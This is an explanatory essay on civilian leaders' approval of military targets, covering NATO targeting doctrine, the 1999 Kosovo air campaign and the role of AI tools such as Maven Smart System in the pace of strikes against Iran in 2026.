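# Political Approval of Military Targets When AI Sets the Pace

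## How a target is chosen, approved and struck

Political approval of military targets is the review by civilian leaders, such as a president, prime minister or defence minister, of what their armed forces propose to attack. Leaders can review a whole category of targets, such as an enemy's air defences, or a single building. In the Kosovo war of 1999, the leaders of several NATO countries approved bombing targets one at a time. Software now helps armed forces find and strike hundreds of targets a day, and some weapons can select and attack a target on their own. Whether leaders can still judge single targets at that pace depends a good deal on the procedure they would be joining.

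When an officer in a military headquarters proposes to destroy a road bridge behind enemy lines, someone has to approve the strike. Who approves it, and whether they have a month or four minutes to decide, depends on how much the planners already know about the bridge, how many civilians the strike is likely to kill, and whether an enemy column is about to cross.

### A bridge that will still be there tomorrow

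Armed forces in NATO put planned strikes through a six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle ("joint" because the army, navy and air force share it). NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets it out for the alliance, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a very similar process for the United States. These strikes are called deliberate targeting, meaning that staff have studied and listed the target hours to years beforehand.

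The targeting cycle begins when political leaders say what they want from the war. The commander turns this into military objectives, such as keeping enemy reinforcements away from a front. In a NATO operation, governments act through the North Atlantic Council, where every member has a seat. The Council approves target sets, which are broad groups of things that work together, and authorises a level of collateral damage for the operation. Governments have therefore given one kind of political approval before anyone nominates a particular target, such as a bridge.

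Once the bridge is nominated, analysts open a file recording what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. They also study it as part of a transport system, because the loss of one crossing means little if trucks can use another a few kilometres upstream. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "cushion" for the amount of disruption a target can absorb and keep working, and "recuperation" for the time and cost of getting it working again. An army loses little if it can lay a pontoon bridge within days.

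Intelligence staff then check the file for accuracy, and a validation board, with legal advisers present, decides whether attacking the bridge would still serve the objective and be lawful. Everyone who approves the target later relies on this check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed nearly 200 civilians, to what appears to have been faulty historical data. If that is right, a more senior approver reading the same file would probably have made the same mistake, unless they had asked how old the information was.

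A validated target goes on the joint target list if it has no special limits, or on the restricted target list if forces may attack it only under stated conditions. For example, a commander may want a bridge left standing because his own army will need it next month, or may forbid the use of a certain weapon against it. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it. The no-strike list, which is not a target list, names hospitals, schools, religious sites, the embassies of countries outside the war, and anything else that international law or policy protects. A government can therefore use policy to spare things that the law would allow it to hit.

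Planners next match a weapon to the bridge and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects. Certified analysts look at what stands near the bridge, then vary the weapon, method and hour of attack to reduce the expected harm. A strike at three in the morning, for example, will usually hit fewer cars than one at five in the afternoon. Some governments also set a casualty threshold, a number of expected civilian deaths above which the strike must go to a higher authority. NATO insists that the estimate should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike or referring it to a higher authority on the numbers alone.

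Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike on a target. It belongs to a particular commander, who can often delegate it. How far down it can go depends on the kind of target, the weapon, the risk and the expected collateral damage. When aircraft are supporting troops on the ground, it can go to a forward air controller, the person who directs the pilot onto the target. The joint force commander, a general or an admiral, would usually approve a strike on an ordinary bridge with few people near it, as one entry on a prioritised list of targets.

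Striking some bridges requires approval from a higher level. In American practice, the President or the Secretary of Defense must review and approve a "sensitive target", and a target can qualify because of likely civilian deaths, diplomatic trouble, environmental damage or public anger. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* ties the category to national-level thresholds, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, senior regional commanders normally set out the criteria in their plans and orders. Officers therefore have a large say in which targets reach civilian leaders. In NATO, a target that exceeds the commander's authority goes to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who is also an officer and can approve it, reject it or send it on to the Council. Member governments may also insist on clearing any target that their own forces would hit, so a single bridge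 may need approval from more than one government.

After approval, a unit plans the mission and confirms that the bridge still matches the description in its file. The unit should call off the attack if the bridge turns out not to be a military objective or if the expected civilian harm has become excessive. After the strike, analysts assess the result. They can often see quickly whether the span is down, but it is harder to tell whether enemy supplies have stopped moving. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that it can take months to learn whether a strike had the effect that justified it.

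### When there is no time for the list

A truck-mounted missile launcher can move before a validation board reviews it. Dynamic targeting covers strikes on targets that forces find or confirm during operations, too late to include in the plan. The cutoff is usually the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the process into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor first picks up something that may be a launcher. Operators identify it, pinpoint its location and estimate how long it will stay there. They keep it in view while others check the strike against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the collateral damage, choose a weapon and get approval. Forces then strike the target and assess the result.

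All the checks still formally apply, but there is less time for each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know an unplanned target in less detail than a planned one. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete almost the whole sequence by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval.

The U.S. Air Force distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting by the time available, and calls it a mistake to distinguish them by whether the target moves. Its manual gives the example of a bridge that ground forces want destroyed at a set hour to trap the enemy. The enemy then advances faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack, so the decision about a stationary target becomes urgent.

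Preparation can recover some of that time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe an American operation in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2003, in which staff chose a target, tracked it until they knew its pattern of movement, and arranged radio broadcasts telling civilians to avoid the area. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. People had already made most of the decisions, so they could make the last one that night. Imagery analysts checked for possible collateral damage, a gunship got clearance to fire, and the attack killed eight fighters.

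For the most urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that commanders decide as much as they can in advance and give authority to whichever lower headquarters has the best information. Both measures make a civilian leader less likely to decide at the moment of the strike. Advance decisions still allow that leader to have a say earlier, but delegation alone does not.

### Lawful, useful, wise

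A proposed target raises at least three questions: whether the strike is lawful, militarily useful, and politically wise. People often argue about a target as if these were a single question.

The law sets two main requirements for a strike. Forces may attack only military objectives, and the civilian losses they expect must not be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Bridges are hard to judge because soldiers and commuters use the same road. Even close allies disagree about how to treat doubtful cases. Under NATO doctrine, officers who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action presume that it is not. The United States entered a formal reservation to that passage and denies that the law contains any such presumption.

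A strike is useful if it advances the objective. A bridge may be a lawful target but not worth bombing, because the enemy has stopped using it or has another. A strike that is both lawful and useful may still be politically unwise. Leaders may refuse it because they fear that it will bring a neighbour into the war, split an alliance or wreck a negotiation. In NATO, political guidance may be stricter than the law of armed conflict but never looser.

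The U.S. military's strike on the B1 bridge at Karaj, near Tehran, on 2 April 2026 shows how far the answers can diverge. American defence officials said they wanted to stop Iran's armed forces from moving weapons across the bridge, according to Axios' *U.S. bombs Iran's civilian infrastructure for first time after "Stone Ages" threat* (2026). An Iranian deputy governor said the strike killed eight people and wounded 95. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported those figures but warned that foreign reporters could not verify them.

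The bridge seems not to have been open, which is a problem for the military reason for striking it. Satellite images from 19 March, analysed in New Lines' *US-Israeli Attacks on Iran Show a Pattern of Double-Tap Strikes*, show it under construction, with only the northern access road apparently paved. The images were taken two weeks before the strike, and an army may have good reason to destroy a supply route before it opens. But the benefit would then be in the future and uncertain, while the harm to civilians is immediate. New Lines quotes a legal argument that on those facts the attack would have broken the rule of proportionality even if the bridge was a military objective. The same facts weaken the case that the attack was useful, though less severely, since a planner who does not count civilian deaths may still want a small or late advantage.

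The strike also had a political purpose. President Trump posted footage of the smoking bridge and told Iran that it was time to make a deal. A politician may see pressure on a government to sign an agreement as a reason for a strike, but such pressure is hard to count as a concrete and direct military advantage, so it does little for the legal case. bne IntelliNews' *Eight killed as strike destroys Iran's landmark B1 bridge in Karaj* reported that Iran responded by calling bridges across the region "legitimate targets" and that an Iranian hacker group threatened one in Abu Dhabi. Someone who thought the strike lawful and useful could still have advised against it because it risked provoking such threats.

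Political involvement does not always restrain targeting. PBS News' *Trump escalates threats, vows to target Iranian bridges and power plants* reports that the president also vowed to destroy one bridge or power plant each time Iran fired on a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. In this case an elected leader named whole categories of target and proposed hitting them as punishment for attacks on ships.

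### Human approval and civilian approval

Computers can be used in this procedure in two ways. A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person gives the order. With the American military's Maven Smart System, for example, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the forces that could strike it and orders the attack, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who decides to release it may not know which target it will hit until after the strike.

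Decision-support software can be used in nearly every step before the order to strike. RUSI lists uses that include identifying objects, proposing courses of action, matching weapons to targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing the result. The person who approves a strike may therefore be reading a file that software largely compiled. RUSI also says that several Western militaries require an "appropriate" or "context-dependent" degree of human involvement. This wording protects human judgement in general but does not guarantee human control of every action.

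Approval by a human is not the same as approval by a civilian leader. A captain who studies a bridge on a screen and orders the strike is usually described as "in the loop", but the captain is unelected and has no mandate to decide whether the strike is worth a wider war. Per-target approval is a stricter standard, which requires a civilian leader to approve or reject one named target before the strike. A civilian leader can also approve an operation without any human approving the target itself. For example, a president might authorise an autonomous weapon to hunt missile launchers in a certain valley for six hours, and no person would then assess the launcher it found.

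Under American doctrine, political leaders normally give guidance and the military commander approves individual targets. The Kosovo campaign departed from this doctrine because political leaders and high-level military commands at first approved individual fixed targets themselves, according to *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress.

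## Kosovo, 1999: leaders approving targets one by one

NATO began bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians, who formed the majority in the Serbian province of Kosovo. The alliance had 19 members at the time. Its leaders had ruled out a ground invasion, and many expected the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, to give way within days, but he held out for 78 days.

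Leaders expected a short war, so they started with a target list short enough to read. *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001), a study by the research organisation RAND for the U.S. Air Force, describes President Bill Clinton reviewing the first night's targets with his defence secretary, William Cohen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Henry Shelton. Other NATO leaders removed some targets because they were too close to civilian buildings. When leaders approved a target reluctantly, planners sometimes switched to a smaller bomb. One in five of the laser-guided bombs that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped on the first night weighed 500 pounds instead of 2,000, which made them less likely to hurt people nearby but also less likely to destroy the target.

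Leaders could review about fifty targets this closely. NATO did not have a smoothly running system for preparing and reviewing more until late April, a month into the war.

### From an analyst's file to a head of government

Work on a typical target began at an American intelligence centre at Molesworth, in England, where analysts combined the latest satellite and drone pictures with other intelligence. The United States owned most of the intelligence equipment and so proposed most of the targets that NATO hit, though other allies proposed some. Planners at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at the American headquarters for Europe in Stuttgart compiled the usual file on each target, with a collateral damage estimate and a legal review. A joint board then reviewed the file and sent it to Admiral James Ellis in Naples, who passed his recommendations to General Wesley Clark. Clark was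 NATO's supreme commander in Europe and the commander of American forces there.

Clark looked at every target himself. In one account that Lambeth relays, he would open a binder during the daily video conference, turn to a numbered target, and ask whether a building was an apartment block or whether the aim point could move a hundred feet. Some of the closest scrutiny of individual targets therefore came from a general, though one who had to keep 19 governments united.

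The more sensitive targets then went to the capitals for approval. By then analysts could predict, for a given bomb and angle of impact, how far broken glass would fly and at what distance it could still pierce skin. Because of these forecasts, civilian leaders often accepted targets they might otherwise have refused, including some in the centre of Belgrade. No reviewer noticed that planners had mistaken the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav military supply headquarters, and American aircraft bombed it.

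Accounts differ on which governments approved individual targets. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air forces, says in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, a lecture he gave after retiring, that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved individual fixed targets. According to Lambeth, only the United States, Britain and France ever reviewed individual aim points. All three insisted on seeing any target that had high political significance or was in or near a civilian area with a significant risk of collateral damage. France also insisted on reviewing targets in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics, whose government was at odds with Milosevic. The other 16 allies voted only on new categories of target. But GAO lists the North Atlantic Council among the bodies that reviewed individual targets, so there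 may have been exceptions.

Lambeth's version is probably closer to the truth. Short is imprecise about who held which office and power (he says the British parliament cleared targets for American bombers based in England), and he may be confusing two kinds of veto. Any government could refuse to let its own aircraft hit a target, and some refused to let other countries' aircraft attack certain targets from bases on their soil. Short sent out a plan for the next day's strikes and waited while the contributing nations consulted their capitals. If a refusal came early enough, he gave the target to an ally with a less restrictive view of the law. If it came when the aircraft were already in the air, he cancelled the strike. Such a refusal might stop a NATO mission but leave the target on the list. France sometimes went further and forbade anyone to hit a target. Short's example is a bridge he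 calls the "Rock-and-roll Bridge".

Once a target was approved, its file went back to Ellis, and staffs in Germany and aboard the American fleet's command ship worked out aim points and weapons. Political authorities could still change their minds. Clark recalled telephoning NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, at the last minute to plead for a target, which he identified by number. GAO found that the higher-level reviews often added two weeks, nearly a fifth of the war's length, to the approval of a single target.

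Even at its strictest, joint political approval covered only part of the bombing. American commanders assigned B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft and cruise missiles separately from NATO's plan, and the Pentagon withheld the details of hundreds of these missions from the allies, partly for fear of leaks. Allied governments had no say over targets for American aircraft operating outside NATO's command, unless the target was politically significant or striking it would endanger civilians.

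### What the Council decided

The North Atlantic Council mostly approved phases of the campaign and kinds of target. On 30 January 1999 it authorised Solana to start the first phase, against air defences and some command posts, once diplomacy had failed. The second phase added Yugoslav forces in Kosovo and a broader range of fixed military targets. The allies' ambassadors argued for more than eight hours, until well past midnight, before agreeing to it. General Klaus Naumann, the German chairman of NATO's Military Committee, urged them to hit the head of the snake as well as its tail, and reportedly infuriated the Greek and Italian representatives, who wanted a pause in the bombing for Easter. Lambeth dates the decision to 27 March. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the U.S. Army, dates it to 28 March. The late hour may explain the difference.

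The Council never formally approved the third phase, which covered military targets throughout Yugoslavia. Lambeth says that the Council consented in practice on 30 March and agreed to certain classes of target within the phase. On 1 April NATO bombed a major bridge over the Danube at Novi Sad, in northern Serbia. The governments had moved to a much wider war without the vote that their own plan called for, but a formal vote would have required all 19 of them to publicly approve something that several disliked.

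After the first week, Clark asked the Council for more freedom and obtained blanket approval for several classes of target, including air defences, command posts, forces in the field and their sources of supply. The more sensitive targets still went to the American, British and French governments. He then told his staff to find 5,000 targets. They persuaded him that Serbia did not contain that many, so he settled on 2,000. Clark later defended the figure as a round number large enough to get past the daily struggle over how many targets had approval.

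### What commanders could decide alone

Short was free to attack Yugoslav tanks and armoured vehicles whenever he saw fit, but by his own account he never saw fit to. He believed that the way to end the war was to put pressure on Milosevic and the people around him, and that hunting dispersed vehicles in wooded hills wasted effort. Clark disagreed and ordered him to send more aircraft against the army in Kosovo. In one video conference Short called the special police headquarters in Belgrade the jewel in the crown. Clark replied that for him it was B-52 bombers over Kosovo, and that his view took precedence over Short's.

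Nardulli and colleagues describe how these strikes worked. The crew of a control aircraft divided Kosovo into a grid and chose areas to attack. Strike pilots reported to this crew, usually just after refuelling, and the crew handed them over to a forward air controller in another aircraft, who checked that they had the right target. Short or his representative gave permission to release weapons. No politician took part, but political limits still applied. Pilots had to identify the target positively and could not attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones.

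Even so, a pilot mistook a convoy of tractors pulling wagons for military lorries and bombed it. Short says he watched the recording five times before he could see what the vehicles were. The pilot had one look while flying at 450 miles an hour, in bad weather and under fire.

Commanders gained some power over fixed targets as the war went on. Cohen and Shelton (2000), in their report to Congress on the campaign, say that NATO delegated approval to military commanders except for selected categories, such as targets in downtown Belgrade or Montenegro and those likely to cause high collateral damage. GAO says that the commanding general, whom it does not name, gained the power to approve mobile targets and any fixed target where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties, but only later in the operation. This seems to conflict with Short's claim that mobile targets were his, though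 both may be right if Short is describing the arrangement for most of the war. By the end, the only fixed targets commanders could approve were military ones with a low collateral damage estimate.

Citing a study by the Center for Naval Analyses, GAO reports that the commanding general approved 778 fixed targets, of which 495 (64 per cent) also needed approval from a higher level. Political leaders reviewed at most 495, and possibly fewer, because some of the higher levels were military. The other 283 went no higher than the general, so politicians did not pick every target in Kosovo.

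Leaders could also take back freedom they had given commanders. On about the fiftieth day, a Saturday, two F-16s bombed a bridge outside Nis that Serbian troops had used to reinforce Kosovo. It was market day, and about 20 civilians were on or near the bridge. Short says that the highest levels of NATO then told him to bomb bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning, and never on weekends, holidays or market days. He accepted that this might save civilians, but objected that Milosevic would work out the pattern within about 48 hours. Milosevic would then need to defend his bridges for only five hours a night, against aircrews whose arrival he could predict.

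### More aircraft than targets

The first strike plan had 51 targets: 35 connected with air defence, seven army and police sites, seven command posts and two industrial sites. According to Nardulli and colleagues, NATO had 344 aircraft to attack them, 214 from the United States and 130 from twelve other allies. The list provided enough targets for three nights of strikes.

By the start of the second week the list had reached about 100 targets. NATO had flown 1,700 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), but only 425 were strikes. This was partly because cloud hid so many targets that aircraft on more than half of the nightly strike sorties returned with their bombs, but slow approval also contributed. On the sixth day Clark asked to hit the defence and interior ministries in Belgrade, and NATO's political leaders refused, calling the idea premature.

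Clark responded by requesting 82 more aircraft from the United States on 9 April and another 300 on 13 April, which would have brought the total to about 800. Ellis and Short both advised against it because they had neither the bases nor enough approved targets. Clark pressed ahead, partly to show Milosevic how much worse the bombing could get. At a summit in Washington on 23 April, NATO's leaders agreed to add military industry, media they considered propaganda outlets, and other strategic targets. By June the alliance could have flown about 1,000 sorties a day. It flew many fewer, mainly because it lacked suitable targets, though weather also grounded aircraft on some days. According to GAO, more than 150 targets were still waiting for approval when the war ended.

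### The dispute over electricity

The longest argument over a type of target was about Serbia's electricity. Air commanders wanted to cut the power because the armed forces used it and because a blackout in Belgrade would pressure the government. But hospitals, water pumps and homes used the same power, and several allies worried about punishing civilians and about who would pay to rebuild the country.

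According to Nardulli and colleagues, NATO began attacking transformers at about the time of the April summit. The United States wanted to go further and attack power generation on a larger scale, but other members, France above all, urged restraint. To meet the French concerns, the Americans offered the CBU-94, a then-secret cluster bomb that releases large numbers of fine carbon-graphite threads. The threads short-circuit the power lines they settle on, and the electricity stays off until workers clear them away, but the power plant survives.

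On 3 May F-117s dropped these bombs on transformers at five locations and temporarily cut off power to most of Serbia. For the next three weeks NATO held back from a general attack on the power grid. Between 24 and 26 May, NATO aircraft struck electrical facilities in Belgrade, Novi Sad and Nis, Serbia's three largest cities, and left most of the country without electricity for days. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms about a week later.

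The French objection changed the weapon and the timing but did not save the grid. For a time, NATO could cause blackouts that workers could repair quickly, and Milosevic had several more weeks to settle before losing more. An officer who thought that heavy attacks on infrastructure would end the war would call those weeks wasted. A French minister could reply that nobody knew in early May whether the milder weapon would be enough, and that a destroyed power station is much harder to repair than a line covered in threads.

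NATO justified the strikes on the grounds that the armed forces needed power, but Nardulli and colleagues think the strikes probably hurt the civilian economy more, since the armed forces were more likely to have generators. If so, the harm that worried the French was a large part of the pressure on Belgrade. When the allies bargained over a bomb, they were making a political decision about how much of that harm to accept.

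### What approval cost

Officers complained about the order in which approvals arrived at least as much as about the delay. Air planners prefer to attack a system all at once, but leaders cleared targets one at a time and at irregular intervals. One official gave GAO the example of an oil refinery. Planners submitted several targets there that, if all were destroyed, would have stopped production, but leaders approved only some, so the strike left the refinery partly working. A leader who had good reasons to spare one building might have made bombing the others nearly pointless without being told.

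GAO reports that leaders also withdrew approval for some targets when aircraft were already on the way, because they were concerned about collateral damage. Several senior Air Force officials called this an inefficient use of aircraft. A pilot who turns back over defended territory has also taken a risk without striking the target.

Wide consultation also created a security risk. Cruise missiles hit two Interior Ministry buildings in Belgrade that had been full of staff a day earlier but were empty by the time of the strike, and American officials suspected that someone had warned the Yugoslavs. Clark said after the war that at least one ally had leaked targeting information. Lambeth reports that the leaks were one reason NATO gave commanders more freedom to bomb without consulting every ally.

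The targets that did get approved were often poor. Short concluded that about half were of questionable value, and described the worst to Air Force interviewers as "stop signs and fire hydrants". His estimate deserves some caution, because he had lost the argument with Clark over what to bomb and he judged value by what would move Milosevic, which nobody could measure. But other officers also told Lambeth, or said elsewhere, that they had bombed things simply because they had approval to do so.

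The military shares the blame for this with political leaders. General Clark demanded 2,000 targets, and his staff met the demand partly by listing things with no connection to Yugoslavia's military strength. The main merit of some aim points was their safe distance from homes. Short says that in the last ten days he was told to attack only targets with low potential for collateral damage, and that nobody told him what effect the strikes should have on Milosevic. Planners who know that targets posing little risk to civilians are easily approved will propose them, whether or not destroying them achieves anything.

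### Whether it held the alliance together

The main argument for the reviews is that they helped keep the alliance together. Cohen and Shelton say NATO reserved sensitive targets for political authorities so that members would know about them in advance, and that this helped sustain the alliance's unity. Both men had run the war from the Pentagon and had an interest in its reputation. GAO, which had less at stake, was more cautious, writing that the allies stayed together "perhaps because of these doctrinal departures".

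NATO was in real danger of splitting. One allied government had a coalition partner that opposed the bombing and threatened to leave if NATO sent ground troops. Greek public opinion was strongly against the war, and opinion in Italy and Germany was divided. In Washington, the House of Representatives tied 213 to 213 on a resolution to authorise the air strikes. The United States could not simply have carried on alone. It supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft, but Cohen and Shelton acknowledge that even the American part of the campaign depended on the allies' airfields and airspace. An ally that lost patience could therefore have closed its bases, in addition to voting against the campaign.

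That makes the political benefit plausible, but it does not show that reviewing individual targets produced it. The allies had other reasons to stay together. Milosevic's mass expulsion of Albanians turned opinion against him, and a defeat would have badly damaged NATO. If Lambeth is right, most of the 19 governments never reviewed an individual target. The reviews may have mattered chiefly to France and Britain, while the rest cared more about the Council's control over the campaign's phases and about how many civilians died. Fairly few did for a bombing campaign of this size. Lambeth puts the number of civilians killed by stray attacks at no more than 500, from about 28,000 munitions. Precise weapons and military lawyers must have helped keep the number down, and nobody has worked out how much the politicians contributed.

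The military estimates of how much the restrictions prolonged the campaign are just as uncertain. Some senior officials told GAO that it had lasted two to three times as long as necessary, which implies that a commander with more freedom could have finished in 26 to 39 days. They were comparing a real war with an American plan that nobody had carried out. GAO relied heavily on interviews with more than 50 serving and retired officers, who could describe exactly how the restrictions had hampered them but were less able to judge what the allied governments would have tolerated.

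They were also judging several restrictions at once. Besides approving targets one by one, NATO escalated gradually, promised publicly not to invade, set vague aims and at first kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet. Any of these could have prolonged the war. The Americans had drafted a larger air campaign before the war, but Clark thought it too big and too unrestricted for NATO to approve. Some senior American officials doubted that the allies would have started bombing if they had expected it to last almost three months. If NATO had not accepted a slow campaign with many vetoes, it might have fought a fast one, but it might also have had to fight without the Italian airfields, or not fought at all.

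The targets of a delegated campaign would have depended on which commander chose them. Short would have gone straight for Belgrade's power stations and ministries, while Clark would have put more effort into finding tanks in Kosovo. Both were experienced, and each thought the other was aiming at the wrong thing. Historians still disagree about why Milosevic gave in. Possible reasons include the bombing of infrastructure, the loss of Russian support and the growing prospect of an invasion. Without knowing which of these persuaded him, nobody can say how many days different targets would have saved.

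The war allows a rough comparison, since leaders reviewed many of the fixed targets while commanders controlled the strikes on mobile ones. Nardulli and colleagues judge the attacks on fixed targets far more successful. This is weak evidence for political approval, because fixed targets such as bridges are easier to find and hit than tanks, which can move and hide under trees.

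## How AI has changed the number and speed of targeting decisions

General Clark wanted 2,000 targets in Yugoslavia, and his staff padded the list to reach that number. In 2026 the United States struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of its war with Iran. American planners had studied Iran for years, and they had software that does much of the work NATO's analysts once did by hand. The main program is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

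### From the camera to the damage report

Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for small anomalies, according to Cameron Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. CSIS reports that in 2022 an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review what the company's satellites collected in a single day.

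Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher drives out of a tunnel. Computer-vision software scans the drone video and puts a yellow box around what it classifies as a launcher, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. CSIS reports large improvements in Maven since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

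Maven shows the launcher on a map with radar returns, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The version used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling the data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he is roughly right, much of the time Maven saves was spent on work that involved little judgement.

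*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also use Maven to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. For each target, Maven ranks the units that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and suggests weapons and a direction of attack. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine separate systems. The request for approval now goes up the chain of command within the same program. After the strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

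Since late 2024 Maven has also included large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Officers can question it in ordinary English, and the models can search thousands of earlier detections for patterns. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining what was timed. Stanley's figures depend on what he is measuring. He told Congress that Maven had cut "targeting timelines" from days to seconds, but that coordinating targeting across the Middle East now took hours instead of weeks.

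Most of the time savings come from finding targets, matching them to weapons and passing the file along faster. Maven gets the file to a minister sooner, but it does not shorten a bomber's flight or help the minister decide whether a strike is worth a dispute with an ally. Stanley said that the same display serves the operator at the front, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the President. In Kosovo, higher-level reviews often added two weeks to the approval of a single target. A president today could see a detection within moments of the analyst, if free to look at it.

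Better detection also creates decisions that nobody would otherwise have faced. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance was trained on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and tore an arm off a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim. Without the software, the commander would probably not have had to decide in the middle of a raid whether to attack that vehicle.

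### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in American history.

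This is impressive but hard to interpret. Probasco watched one of the development exercises and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system. She left out operational details because American forces still use the system, so readers cannot tell whether "performance" meant the number of targets processed, the time taken or something else. The Iraq cell was also working in a war rather than an exercise, against people who were trying to hide.

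Even if the result is accurate, it is mainly about labour. If 20 people produce what 2,000 once did, each handles a hundred times as much. Many of the other 1,980 presumably moved data around, and losing that work is no cause for regret. But some of them could also have noticed that a file was wrong.

Army leaders hope to go further, with units making 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to leave a target alone. That would allow 72 seconds per decision if 20 people shared the work equally, or 3.6 seconds if a single commander made every decision.

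The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He attributed the growth to the war with Iran.

### The campaign against Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. At a briefing two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the United States had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a transcript from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that, in a June court declaration, Stanley gave a figure of 2,000 targets for the first four days.

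U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, put the total at about 6,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026). According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Neither count includes Israel's strikes.

The bombing campaign in Iran started faster than any other recent American or Israeli campaign. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by a group that monitors civilian harm, found that Israel hit only about half as many targets even in the opening days of its 2023 bombing of Gaza.

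AI's role in this is much less clear. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concluded that it was unclear exactly how, and how much, American forces used Maven and other AI tools. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to the news agency AFP on Maven's performance in the war. RUSI could not establish how closely people supervised the software.

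It would help to know how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found first, and how many were already in a file that it only displayed. CSIS describes the first day's total as ten times what was possible before Maven. Some of that speed must have come from the more than 100 aircraft in the opening wave, and some from the months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets that Caine said came before the operation.

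It is not even clear which AI model took part. Stanley credited Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping forces deliver more than 2,000 munitions against those first 2,000 targets, but did not explain how they had used it. CSIS had named Anthropic's Claude as the model behind Maven's language features, and thought it unclear whether any competitor's model would become available there. Both models may have been in use. Stanley made his statement to support a motion to dismiss a lawsuit against the power plant that supplies xAI's data centres, so he had a reason to present Grok as indispensable.

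### What a leader could review in two hours

If a president had to approve every target, the number of targets alone would leave little time for each. Suppose the president spent two hours a day on targets, which is generous given the job's other duties. The table divides those two hours, or 7,200 seconds, by the number of targets, using the official totals above. The times are approximate because officials gave the first-day and 38-day totals as minimums and rounded the 13-day total.

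| Period | Targets per day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, first strike plan, reviewed in one day | 51 | 141 seconds |
| Iran, day 1 | 1,000 | 7 seconds |
| Iran, days 2 to 4 | 333 | 22 seconds |
| Iran, days 5 to 13 | 444 | 16 seconds |
| Iran, days 14 to 38 | 280 | 26 seconds |
| Iran, all 38 days | 342 | 21 seconds |

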